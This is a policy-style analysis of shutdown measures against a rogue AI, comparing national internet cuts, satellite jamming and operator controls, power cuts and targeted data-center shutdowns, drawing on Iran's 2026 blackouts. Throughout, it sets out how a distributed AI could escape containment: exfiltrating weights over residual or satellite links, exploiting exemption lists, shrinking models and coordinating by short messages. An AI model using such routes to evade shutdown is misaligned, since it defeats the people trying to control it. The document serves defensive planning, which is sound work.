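Scans of the internet can also count machines that don't exist. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, saw about 935,000 machines in Iran before the January shutdown and about 3.3 million after each time access was restored. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to equipment at Iran's gateway answering one type of query on behalf of other addresses, including some that cannot belong to any device. During the second shutdown, the same false answers raised the count sevenfold, which made Iran seem to recover although access hadn't really changed.

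A government would therefore need to compare routes, probes and actual traffic to check whether it had cut its links. Measurements from outside also cannot show whether machines inside the country can still reach one another, so a team on the domestic network would have to test that.

### Cables and phone signals at the border

A country that loses one big cable rarely goes completely offline. When an undersea cable serving the Republic of Congo failed in January 2026, traffic fell 82% below its expected level, and the national telecom company switched to backups. A fiber cut in Saint Lucia that June took one of the island's largest providers offline, but national traffic fell by only about 60%. Both accidents happened in small countries with few cables, so disconnecting a large country this way would take many separate cuts.

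Land cables can be harder to account for, because they often run beside railways, pipelines and power lines, and the owner may not be a telecom company. The government can usually get a list from its regulator, but the list may omit private links and unused fibers. Iran's task was easier because its main gateway also managed the foreign connections. On the evening of January 8, TIC disconnected from several foreign carriers, including Russia's state-owned Rostelecom.

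Mobile signals cross borders, and in open country a mast can sometimes serve phones tens of kilometers away. North Koreans near the Chinese border have long used smuggled Chinese phones to call abroad, despite severe punishments. A government can jam these signals, but jamming also disrupts legitimate calls on both sides of the border. It would do better to ask its neighbor to turn down the power of the nearest masts.

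An AI could use such a link, though it would be slow, if someone brought a phone with a foreign SIM card within range. Most data centers are too far from a border for this, so it is probably a minor gap in a shutdown. Satellite internet works far from any border. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that an Iranian deputy minister said that month that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the electricity instead.

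### Could the United States cut the whole internet?

A national cut leaves the AI's copies abroad online, so a government might consider shutting down the internet everywhere. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. The options he examines target internet routing, domain names and physical links.

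The largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, can reach the whole internet through agreements to exchange traffic with one another for free. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. They could instead block new routes and then ignore withdrawals from their neighbors, which would prolong the outage. A large provider accidentally ignored withdrawals in 2020.

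This would work only if the US government could take control of nearly all the Tier 1 providers at the same time, and Vermeer thinks most are probably based abroad. The providers would also have to be able to stop routing quickly. The AI would have to be unable to set up fast routes of its own through smaller networks, which he thinks may be an unrealistic assumption for a very capable system. Monitoring tools might also detect the change and automatically reverse it.

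He considers a shortcut through BGPSec, a security system in which networks check certificates before accepting a route. Five regional registries are the root authorities for these certificates, so they are a possible central point of control. If the registries revoked the Tier 1 providers' certificates, networks using BGPSec would reject those providers' routes. But few networks use it. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security program, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version.

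The 13 root name servers have only 12 operators. Nine have headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer suggests that targeting the root servers may be the easier option, although an order would have to reach all of the nearly 2,000 machines around the world that answer queries for them.

Shutting down the root servers would take effect slowly, because many other servers keep copies of their information. He estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day, unless administrators switched to saved copies. The AI may not need domain names anyway, because it could store the numerical addresses of its other copies. He writes that "DNS is a solution to a human problem". Shutting down the root servers therefore seems like a poor choice, since ordinary people would lose most of the web and e-mail while a prepared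 AI might lose very little.

The world has more than 1,500 active internet exchange points, by the count Vermeer cites, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement between countries. He concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful.

Partial disconnection looks more feasible. A few exchange points carry a disproportionate share of international traffic, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20, together with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt a large majority of all traffic. Some regions might lose their connections entirely. Elsewhere, traffic could still move over links within countries, satellites, and the private cables that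 large technology companies use to bypass public exchanges.

The share of traffic lost is not a very good guide to what the AI would lose. Much of the internet's traffic is video, which an AI can do without. The 1 gigabit per second left at Uganda's exchange point was less than 2% of normal, but it could have carried a terabyte of weights in about two hours if nothing else had been using it. In practice, an AI would have to compete with everyone else for the surviving links, and operators would probably give priority to emergency traffic.

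Vermeer says that all of these options would contain the AI but not eradicate it. People would still have to remove it from the machines it was on, and organize that work without the internet.

### What a national cut does to a distributed AI

Suppose an AI has 1,000 running copies, 700 of them in one country, and the government cuts every link at the border. The 300 copies abroad lose contact with the 700 but otherwise carry on. The 700 also keep running, and if the domestic network still works, they can continue to communicate, spread and attack targets inside the country. Only a copy split between machines on both sides of the border would stop.

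To separate the 700 copies from one another, the government would have to shut down domestic networks as well, as Iran did at first in January. This would hamper the copies much more, but it would also cut off most of the services a domestic network is meant to protect.

A border cut makes more sense for a country with few copies inside it. If all 1,000 were abroad, the cut would keep most of them from reaching the country's power plants, banks and computers. Iran's government has cited protection against cyberattacks as a reason for its shutdowns. But Madory cites the researcher Sara Bazoobandi's argument that the blackout never meaningfully limited Iran's adversaries. Those adversaries were states with aircraft and missiles, so a cut might do more against an AI that could act only through the internet.

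The speed of the cut also matters. When Iran's main cut began on January 8, traffic fell by 90% in the first half hour, so most transfers of a terabyte-sized model that started then would have failed. But the first IPv6 withdrawals had come nearly five hours earlier, which left enough time to send two copies abroad at 1 gigabit per second. A government facing an AI should avoid such visible preparations and shut its gateways as close to simultaneously as it can.

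### Do slow, unreliable links still help?

A partial cut can greatly slow the spread of a large model. If each machine's connection slowed from 100 megabits per second to 10, the number of terabyte-sized copies could double in about nine days instead of 22 hours. Broken connections would slow the copying further. Network operators could also notice long transfers more easily when links are scarce.

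Slow connections would hinder smaller models less. A 20-gigabyte model, which could run on a good gaming graphics card, would take about four and a half hours to transfer at 10 megabits per second. An AI might therefore switch to smaller models during a shutdown.

Slow links do little to stop copies of the AI from coordinating. A 1,000-word message is only about 6 kilobytes, so even a very bad connection can carry plans, passwords and lists of targets. Copies could also agree in advance on what to do if they lost contact. To stop coordination, the authorities have to block the messages completely or find the accounts and machines that relay them. However, long delays could cause mistakes if copies are working closely together on an attack.

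The same cut slows down the people hunting the AI. They need to compare records with foreign companies, warn owners and send out security updates, and many of their tools run in the cloud. Iran's January shutdown also blocked international voice calls, except for brief periods of limited outgoing service. A government could exempt its investigators from the cut, but the AI might exploit those exemptions. Separate phone or radio links, set up and tested beforehand, would be safer for messages between response teams. Updates for millions of home computers are harder to deliver because they have to travel over the public network that the government has just cut.

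## Does satellite internet get around a network shutdown?

Satellite internet can carry traffic out of a country that has cut every cable, because the only equipment it needs there is the customer's dish. A government can jam the signal, as Iran did in January 2026, but jamming works unevenly. The satellite operator can do much more, since it can slow a dish's connection, locate the dish or refuse to serve it. Satellite internet therefore weakens a shutdown most when the government can't get the operator's help.

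### How traffic travels by satellite

A user terminal is a flat antenna, small enough to carry under one arm, that steers its beam electronically toward a passing satellite. Starlink, the largest service, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Its satellites orbit roughly 500 kilometers up, so a signal takes only a few milliseconds to go up and come down. Older internet satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometers up, which adds about half a second to every exchange. But a low satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so the operator needs thousands to keep one always in view.

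The satellite passes the traffic to a ground station, which connects to the ordinary internet by fiber. In the simplest arrangement, one satellite has to be in range of both the terminal and the ground station. A satellite at Starlink's height can serve places up to about 900 kilometers away, so the terminal and the ground station can be at most about 1,800 kilometers apart. Laser links between satellites remove this limit. The satellites relay the traffic from one to the next until it reaches one above a ground station, which may be in another country. Traffic from a terminal in Tehran therefore joins the internet abroad without passing through Iran's state gateway.

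At the start of 2026, Starlink had more than 9,000 working satellites and over 9 million customers, and both numbers have grown since. In early 2025, Ookla, a company that runs speed tests, measured typical US Starlink speeds of about 105 megabits per second for downloads and 15 for uploads. The upload speed would limit how fast a rogue AI could send its weights out of a country.

A terminal also needs a clear view of the sky, an active account, and power. A standard one draws up to about 100 watts, so a 1-kilowatt-hour portable battery can run it for at least ten hours. An Iranian deputy minister suggested cutting the electricity to stop Starlink, but that would work poorly against anyone with a battery or a car.

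An AI can't install a satellite dish itself, so it would need a person's help or access to a computer at a site that already had a terminal. One terminal can connect a whole building. Sites with terminals are common in countries where satellite internet is legal, because ships, farms and mines depend on it and many offices keep it as a backup.

### Starlink in Iran in January 2026

Starlink has no license in Iran, and a 2025 law made using it punishable by prison, but people smuggled terminals in. In January 2026, activists usually put the number at about 50,000, but nobody could check this because owners had reason to hide them. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the US government had smuggled in roughly 6,000 more after Iran's crackdown on protesters.

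Fifty thousand terminals is about one for every 1,800 Iranians, so even with sharing, most of the public stayed offline. An AI would need far fewer, because one terminal at each site where it was running would be enough to keep its copies connected.

Trouble with Starlink began about the same time as the national shutdown on January 8. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a digital-rights organization, said his monitoring showed terminals losing about 30% of their packets, the small units in which data travels, and 80% in some areas. IranWire, a news site run from outside the country, reported that the loss rose from about 30% to more than 80% within hours that first evening. The two accounts may be based on the same data. A few days later Alp Toker, the founder of NetBlocks, told Reuters that access was "patchy, but still there".

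These figures could understate the damage, since a terminal that has lost its connection completely can't report anything. They are also too few to map the jamming city by city.

There are two main ways to jam a satellite terminal. One is to send false or noisy GPS signals, because the terminal uses GPS to work out where it is and where to point. The other is to transmit noise on the frequencies that the terminal and satellite use. The terminal receives signals mainly from a narrow patch of sky, so a jammer on the ground has to be powerful or nearby. Rashidi suspected that Iran was doing more than jamming GPS.

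Jammers have to be near the terminals they disrupt, which probably explains why the losses varied so much. Suppose one jammer can disrupt every terminal within 5 kilometers. About ten would cover the city of Tehran, but covering all of Iran would take about 21,000. A government can therefore make satellite internet unreliable in a capital much more easily than it can remove it from the whole country.

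The satellite operator can also help users get around a shutdown. In mid-January, activists who had helped bring terminals into Iran said SpaceX had waived its subscription fee there and updated the terminals' software to resist the jamming.

Iran also tried to confiscate the terminals. State media announced seizures of equipment, and residents of northern Tehran described raids on apartment buildings with satellite dishes. Even 1,000 seizures would have removed only 2% of the estimated total, but the raids may have frightened many more owners into switching theirs off.

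In October 2026, the head of Iran's National Center for Cyberspace, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, claimed that the January operation had disabled the terminals and was a complete success, the first of its kind for Iran, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report of his remarks. The measurements suggest a more limited result. Iran badly disrupted the service, perhaps making it unusable in some places, but a terminal losing 30% of its packets is still online. Aghamiri also had a political reason to sound confident, because Israel's prime minister had held up a Starlink terminal at the United Nations less than two weeks earlier.

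Musk has exaggerated how well Starlink can withstand attack. In October he called it the only system in Ukraine that "cannot be jammed or blown up, at least for now" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). Iran's jamming shows that a state can seriously disrupt the service.

### What an AI could send over a jammed link

The table compares a normal upload speed with the speed that would remain if four in five packets were lost. The last column applies only if the software resends lost packets efficiently. Ordinary software would do much worse, because it slows down when packets are lost.

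| What the AI sends | Size | At 15 megabits per second | With 80% packet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command or a 1,000-word message | Up to 6 kilobytes | Under a second | A few seconds |
| A small model | 20 gigabytes | About 3 hours | About 15 hours |
| A large model | 1 terabyte | About 6 days | About a month |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | Almost 10 days | About 7 weeks |

Jamming as heavy as the worst reported from Iran would make it much harder for a large model to copy itself out by satellite. Even without jamming, a home or office terminal that uploaded at full speed for six days would be unusual enough for the satellite operator to notice. But the same jamming would hardly affect commands and messages, so copies already in place could keep coordinating.

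Running one model across many satellite-connected sites would be about as slow as splitting it over the ordinary internet, because data takes around 45 milliseconds to travel from one terminal to another. Heavy packet loss would make it even slower.

### What the operator can do

A satellite operator has to know roughly where each terminal is to aim a beam at it. The operator also knows each terminal's account and how much data the terminal is sending. With this information, the operator can block a terminal, an account or an area without jamming signals or sending anyone to remove equipment.

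SpaceX has shut off satellite terminals before. In October 2025 it said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centers in Myanmar. In February 2026, to stop Russian troops from using smuggled terminals, Ukraine's government drew up a list of approved ones and SpaceX cut off the others in the area. Russian units at the front reported losing communications soon afterward.

An approved list like Ukraine's would suit a shutdown aimed at an AI. Hospitals and emergency teams could register their terminals and stay online while other terminals lost service. The operator could also give investigators the locations of terminals that had been active since the shutdown began. If the cables were down, a data center still sending traffic by satellite would be an obvious place to look. But as with any exemption, an AI could exploit the list, in this case by breaking into a computer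 connected to an approved terminal.

SpaceX could presumably also shut down Starlink everywhere at once, because the whole network depends on central software. On July 24, 2025, Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours, even though its satellites and terminals were undamaged. SpaceX blamed software services that run the core of the network. A deliberate shutdown would cut off ships, aircraft and remote towns, and Musk has said that Ukraine's front line "would collapse immediately" without the service.

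Central control is also a weakness, because an AI that broke into the operator's systems might be able to approve its own terminals or block those of the people hunting it.

Iran has tried to use international rules to get SpaceX to disable the Starlink terminals in the country. It complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. In 2024, a board of the agency asked the United States and Norway, which were responsible for Starlink's radio filings, to have the terminals disabled. The terminals kept working, and in January 2026 Iran had to fall back on jamming and raids.

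### Who slowed Ukraine's terminals in October 2026?

Ukraine depends on SpaceX far more than Iran does, and in October 2026 the operator's controls disrupted its use of drones. Ukraine controls drones through Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which uses the same satellites. On the morning of October 14, soldiers began reporting restrictions on Starshield, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026). Terminals on fast-moving drones stopped working. The next day they worked in motion again, but only up to 160 kilometers per hour, according to a person in Ukraine's Defense Ministry quoted in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026).

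The cap is fairly well established, because soldiers, the ministry and an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky all described it. It is much less clear who ordered it.

The Straits Times carried a Reuters report based on two unnamed US officials and an unnamed Western official. They said the order came from inside the White House and that Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. They didn't say who had made the decision. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else in the White House had.

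Five days later, CBS News, also citing unnamed sources, reported in *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* that the restrictions were Musk's decision. Musk had already said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that any limits were therefore up to the military and ultimately the president. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions.

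Musk came closest to an admission on October 24, when he wrote that Ukraine had broken the civilian Starlink service's rules by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. Ukrainian officials disputed that they had broken the rules, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). Musk's statement indicates that SpaceX restricted Starlink but does not show who limited Starshield.

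Both anonymous accounts could be partly right. Someone in the White House might have asked for a slowdown and Musk might have agreed to it, or the two services might have slowed for different reasons. Nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general for an inquiry, which could have helped clarify this. The inspector general answered that the Air Force was better placed to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026).

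Reports conflict on whether the speed restrictions have ended. Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, reported that Ukraine's Defense Ministry said on October 24 that it was recording stable connections at more than 400 kilometers per hour. Silverman, writing the same day, quoted Zelensky's adviser as saying that the cap remained. By mid-November, Ukraine was reporting new limits. One official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day, while SpaceX said that nothing had changed, according to Katola (2026), in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*. Two soldiers told Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, that the cap was still in place. Zelensky said SpaceX had blamed a technical problem, but he did not believe that explanation.

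If SpaceX is right, the November fault was accidental, but Ukraine still had to wait for SpaceX to fix it. The restrictions also did harm away from the front. Zelensky said interceptor drones lost contact above the cap, so they could not catch Russia's jet-powered drones, which were getting through to electrical substations.

For a government planning to shut down an AI, the confusion over authority matters as much as the technical control. Soldiers, senators and allied governments spent weeks trying to learn who had slowed one service. In an emergency, SpaceX would need to verify quickly that an order to cut off a region was genuine, and hospitals that lost service by mistake would need to know whom to call. The government should set procedures for both in advance.

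A speed cap also wouldn't work against most AIs, because a dish on a data center's roof doesn't move. The operator would have to block the dish by location or account.

### Phones and rival constellations

Some satellites can connect directly to ordinary phones. T-Mobile has sold such a service in the United States since July 2025, using Starlink satellites, and recent iPhones can send messages through Globalstar's satellites. These connections are slow because a phone's antenna is small and weak, and everyone under the same beam shares a few megabits per second. Even with 4 megabits per second to itself, a phone would need about 23 days to send a terabyte. The services can still carry commands and short messages, and they don't require a dish that police could find.

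Starlink's competitors are much smaller. OneWeb, owned by the French company Eutelsat, has about 650 satellites. Amazon Leo, formerly Project Kuiper, had just over 200 in early 2026. China's two main constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, together had more than 200 at the start of the year, out of well over 20,000 planned. The European Union is preparing its own system, IRIS², for around 2030.

SpaceX's competitors are still launching satellites. In November, SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026) appeared beside announcements of launches for 32 OneWeb and 40 Amazon Leo satellites. SpaceX was due to launch the OneWeb satellites, so even a rival can depend on it for rockets.

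With more satellite constellations, a shutdown needs more companies to cooperate. If four operators had to act, and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so in time, the chance that all four would is about 66%. Independence is a rough assumption, because a threat to every country might persuade all of them, while a quarrel between two governments could make one refuse. Chinese and American operators, for example, might hesitate to cut off customers at the request of the other country's government.

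Each satellite system needs its own kind of terminal, which limits the damage if one operator refuses to help with a shutdown. A Starlink dish can't switch to Guowang when SpaceX cuts it off, and an AI can't use a constellation that has no terminals or compatible phones near its machines. A government could also restrict sales of terminals from operators that won't promise to help in an emergency, though Iran's experience suggests smugglers would still bring some in.

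The United States is best placed to shut down satellite internet, since SpaceX and Amazon are American companies and the Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer. With the companies' cooperation, it could probably cut off most satellite terminals on its territory within hours. A government without that cooperation, such as Iran's, would have to jam signals in its cities and search for dishes one at a time. An AI that needed only to send short messages could keep using the terminals the government missed.

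## How does a data-center shutdown compare with a national one?

A targeted data-center shutdown does far less harm than a national shutdown, and it can stop more of the AI in the first few days if investigators know where the AI is running. A national internet cut doesn't require finding the AI, but it leaves every machine on. A national power cut eventually stops even the machines investigators haven't identified, but data centers with generators are among the last to shut down.

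| | Targeted shutdown | National internet cut | National power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours at a cooperative site, but finding the site can take days or weeks | A few hours where the state controls the gateways | Seconds for most homes, 12 to 72 hours or more for most data centers |
| What it stops | Copies at the chosen sites | Traffic with other countries, and between copies at home if domestic networks go down too | Nearly every machine without its own power supply |
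| What it leaves | Copies in unlisted clusters, on consumer devices and abroad | Every copy, still running | Copies abroad and at sites with private power plants |
| Harm to people | Lost services for the sites' customers | Lost income, failed payments, families out of contact | Danger to life from failures in hospitals, water, heating and phones |
| Reversal | One site at a time, after inspection | Hours to days, but the AI's copies reconnect too | Hours to days, but the AI's copies can restart too |

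None of these measures deletes a dormant copy.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI has 10,000 units of compute (all the numbers in this example are invented). In one country, known data centers hold 7,000 units, unlisted clusters hold 800, and consumer devices hold 200. The other 2,000 units are abroad.

| Measure | Units still running | Running units that can reach the global internet |
|---|---|---|
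| Perfect targeted shutdown | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| National internet cut | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| National power cut, while backup power lasts | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| National power cut, after backup power fails | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Targeted shutdown and internet cut together | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The power cut stops 1,000 more units than the targeted shutdown, those in unlisted clusters and on consumer devices. But this assumes that no site in the country makes its own power. If a seventh of the compute in the known data centers ran on private gas plants, the power cut would also leave 3,000 units running. The government could send people to switch those plants off by hand, but then it would be carrying out a targeted shutdown as well.

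The power cut also takes time to work. Suppose everything except the consumer devices has three days of fuel. In the first week, the AI would have 9,800 units for three days and 2,000 for four, a total of 37,400 unit-days of computing. An immediate targeted shutdown would leave it 21,000 over the same week. The blackout would have to last more than 23 days before the AI had done less computing than under the targeted shutdown. With 12 hours of fuel, the blackout would reach that point in about four days.

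A real targeted shutdown would have to wait for a search, though. Each day of searching gives the AI another 7,000 unit-days, so if the search took more than about two and a third days, a blackout that began at once would do better over the first week. OpenAI took 12 days to link its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The targeted shutdown would probably also be incomplete. If the authorities stopped only 77% of the known units, about 4,600 units would stay on.

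The result depends most on where the AI is running. If known data centers held only 2,000 units and unlisted clusters and consumer devices held 6,000, a perfect targeted shutdown would leave 8,000 units running. The power cut would still leave 2,000 running once backups failed.

The government cannot switch off the 2,000 units abroad by acting at home. If other governments shut down half of them, every number in the table would fall by 1,000. That equals the extra reduction from choosing the blackout over the targeted shutdown, and it would not require cutting off anyone's electricity.

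When an internet cut ends, all 8,000 domestic units are still running and can reconnect. A government can keep the 7,000 units in known data centers switched off for months while it inspects them, because the rest of the country keeps working. Combining a data-center shutdown with an internet cut would leave only 1,000 units running in the country, with no connection to the 2,000 abroad.

### What national internet cuts have cost

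Most estimates of the direct cost of Iran's 88-day shutdown in 2026 are around $30 million to $40 million a day. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave that range in April and put the total at $70 million to $80 million with indirect losses. Factnameh (2026), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, reached a similar direct cost with a simple formula:

daily loss = (annual GDP ÷ 365) × the digital economy's share of GDP

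Iran's GDP was about $371 billion, and an official put the digital share at about 4%, which puts the cost of a national shutdown at roughly $41 million a day. Voidly's *Cost of an internet shutdown* says NetBlocks uses the same formula in its Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST). *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* reports that NetBlocks estimated the cost of Iran's January shutdown at more than $37 million a day.

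NetBlocks calls the results of its *Cost of Shutdown Tool* "rough estimates". The digital share used in the formula is hard to measure. Iran International put Iran's at 5% to 6%, and using 6% would raise the daily loss to $61 million. The formula also assigns the same cost to every hour, although a shop may make up an hour of lost sales later but close for good after losing two months of them. Voidly adds that the formula omits secondary effects such as cancelled flights and disrupted supply chains.

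The formula can also overstate the loss because it assumes that all digital business stops. Iran kept its domestic network running during the second shutdown, and digital businesses lost an average of about $2.2 million a day during the war, according to ministry figures in Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War*. In January, when the authorities also disabled the domestic network, businesses lost about $111 million in 238 hours, or $11 million a day. The ministry attributes the smaller daily loss during the war to the working domestic network and to companies moving their data to Iranian data centers.

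The ministry had a reason to make the second shutdown look cheap, and its minister had said that the shutdown was costing more than $35 million a day. Still, cutting connections only at the border probably costs less than also cutting them inside the country. A government fighting an AI would therefore face a trade-off, because the cheaper cut also lets the AI's domestic copies keep working together.

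Other estimates varied just as much. Abbas Ashtiani, an official at an Iranian industry body, put the losses at $10 million to $15 million a day in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*. He later raised this to $30 million to $35 million, according to Iran Daily's *Prolonged Internet outages push Iran’s digital economy to brink*, which also quotes an assessment that no definitive figures exist. Iran was at war and under a blockade at the time, so it is hard to separate losses caused by the shutdown from other losses.

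The harm to ordinary people is easier to see. In Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026), a woman in Tehran says she could barely speak to her sons abroad for months. A gigabyte of data at times cost about $7.50, around 100 times the usual price. Reconnecting didn't undo all the damage. A gamer in Isfahan who had built a large online following said he had been "erased from the algorithm", and other people who made videos for a living had sold their equipment.

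Government internet shutdowns cost $19.7 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, which used NetBlocks' tool and counted 212 shutdowns in 28 countries. This total is a poor guide to the cost of cutting off one country completely. Fewer than half of the 120,095 hours of disruption were full blackouts, and most of the rest were blocks on social media. Russia accounted for $11.9 billion of the total. Of that, $3.73 billion, which Top10VPN calls an approximation, came from a restriction that let only the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load. Top10VPN also counts overlapping disruptions separately, so one country can have more hours of disruption than there are in a year.

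The Internet Society (2025) offers a more elaborate method called NetLoss. It predicts how likely a shutdown is from a country's elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how the predicted shutdowns affect GDP, unemployment and foreign investment. This is meant to separate the effect of a shutdown from the effect of the crisis around it. But it works only if elections and earlier shutdowns don't affect the economy in any other way, which is doubtful, because investors may hold back before a tense election even if the internet stays on.

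The only US estimate from NetBlocks' tool dates from 2019. Statista's *Internet Shutdowns Have Massive Economic Consequences* puts the cost of one day without any internet at $7.3 billion, about 120 times the estimate for Iran that year. A week would have cost about $51 billion. The cost today would presumably be higher, since the economy has grown and more of it depends on the internet.

A national power cut would do more harm than an internet cut, because it stops most of the same services and much else. The Iberian blackout lasted less than a day, and press reports attributed at least eight deaths to it. Gruetzemacher expects a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure to disrupt medical care, food and water for very many people. He also warns that losing digital infrastructure for several days could break supply chains, and that cold countries could be especially vulnerable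 if they lost natural gas in winter.

An Iranian deputy minister's remark about cutting the electricity to stop Starlink is hard to take literally. Digital Impact Lab points out that a power cut would also stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and the state's own work, and reads the remark as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals.

### How a blanket cut disables the people hunting the AI

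An internet cut can lock investigators out of their own systems. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* notes that even blocking VPNs and encrypted web connections can disrupt company e-mail and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, to log in. An engineer who can't get the code can't log in to inspect a server, even one that is in the same country and working normally.

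Investigators also lose evidence in a national shutdown. They often find a compromised machine from its network traffic, and a disconnected copy of the AI sends very little. A power cut erases a computer's working memory. Weights on a disk would survive, but an agent's latest instructions, or the keys needed to read its encrypted files, might exist only in that memory. In a targeted shutdown, investigators can copy the memory before they switch the machine off.

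Defenders may also need their own AI. Vermeer argues that an AI built to hunt the rogue one could have a big advantage, because it could use whole data centers while the rogue AI had to find computing power on machines it had broken into. A national power cut would remove that advantage as the data centers ran out of fuel. A targeted shutdown would let defenders keep using any data centers known to be clean.

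Vermeer suggests first releasing such tools to hunt the rogue AI, then cutting the internet to stop it from spreading further. The tools could then reach infected machines while the network still worked, but the rogue AI would also have time to respond. He calls the tools speculative, so a government could not count on having one.

Exemptions for defenders and essential businesses tend to multiply. About six weeks into Iran's second shutdown, the Chamber of Commerce confirmed that 91,000 commercial card holders would be invited to register for the "Pro Internet" service, according to Factnameh. If an AI had a copy on the network of one in 1,000 of those businesses, it would have about 91 possible routes out of the country.

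### The case for escalating in steps

Gruetzemacher's three severity classes are one way to choose among these measures. They range from action at a single facility (Class 0) to emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as electricity (Class 2). Class 1 includes both a targeted shutdown of many data centers and a national internet cut, although the internet cut would do much more harm. Gruetzemacher admits that the lines between the classes are not clear-cut.

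His rule for choosing a class is that the response should do roughly as much damage as the incident that triggers it. Officials would restrict important infrastructure only once the AI was causing about as much harm as the restrictions would. They would cut power nationally only if the threat exceeded the near-certain catastrophe of the cut.

He treats accidents differently from incidents in which an AI resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock trading when prices plunge. They act at once and are easy to reset. Against an AI that resists, he recommends escalating in steps, each approved by a higher level of government. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

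This approach does the country little harm if the alarm is false or the problem is confined to one data center. Investigators may also learn from the early steps how far the AI has spread before anyone has to decide whether to shut down the grid. Gruetzemacher would require extremely confident verification before a Class 2 shutdown, and he thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for one because of the harm a false alarm could do.

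### The case against a slow escalation

An AI resisting control can use the time between steps to spread. At 100 megabits per second, copies of a 1-terabyte model could double every 22 hours in the AI's best case. If officials spent three days on each step, ten copies could grow to nearly 100 by the start of the second step and more than 900 by the start of the third. Most real attempts to copy the model would probably fail, but even much slower growth could outpace a government that waited for proof at every step.

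Damage is also a late signal, because an AI that is quietly copying itself may do almost no visible harm. A rule based on harm would therefore keep the response small while a small response could still work. Gruetzemacher recognizes much of this problem and warns that confident verification may be slow.

Another reason to act early is that containment may be ineffective if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger, as Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials might spend part of a crisis debating whether it qualifies as an emergency.

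A rough calculation shows when an early national cut would be worth its cost. Suppose a week without the internet costs the United States $51 billion, and waiting would raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Cutting at once is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than $5.1 trillion, about a sixth of a year's US output. This assumes that the cut would remove all of that extra risk. If it removed only half, because some of the AI was abroad, the catastrophe would have to cost more than $10.2 trillion. The calculation also leaves out the people who might die if the cut caused emergency services to fail.

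The case for acting quickly is strongest for measures that do little harm. A government loses little by isolating ten suspect data centers in the first hour, even if nine turn out not to be involved, so it has no good reason to isolate them one at a time. It should be much slower to cut a nation's electricity, because doing so on a false alarm could kill people and the cut might take days to affect the AI. Officials could also save time by settling the legal authority for each measure in advance and preparing each step during the one before.

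Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit breakers with very high thresholds might be useful in an extreme case, where an AI had damaged the government's ability to respond. He also suggests that a default plan may be needed in case nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. An automatic system would itself be a target, since anyone who could trigger it falsely could shut down the country.

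### What officials chose in a RAND exercise

RAND ran its exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents four times, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour run, participants played members of a National Security Council committee.

In the first half, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Participants did not know who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. By then, officials had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and the agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents did not communicate.

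The participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

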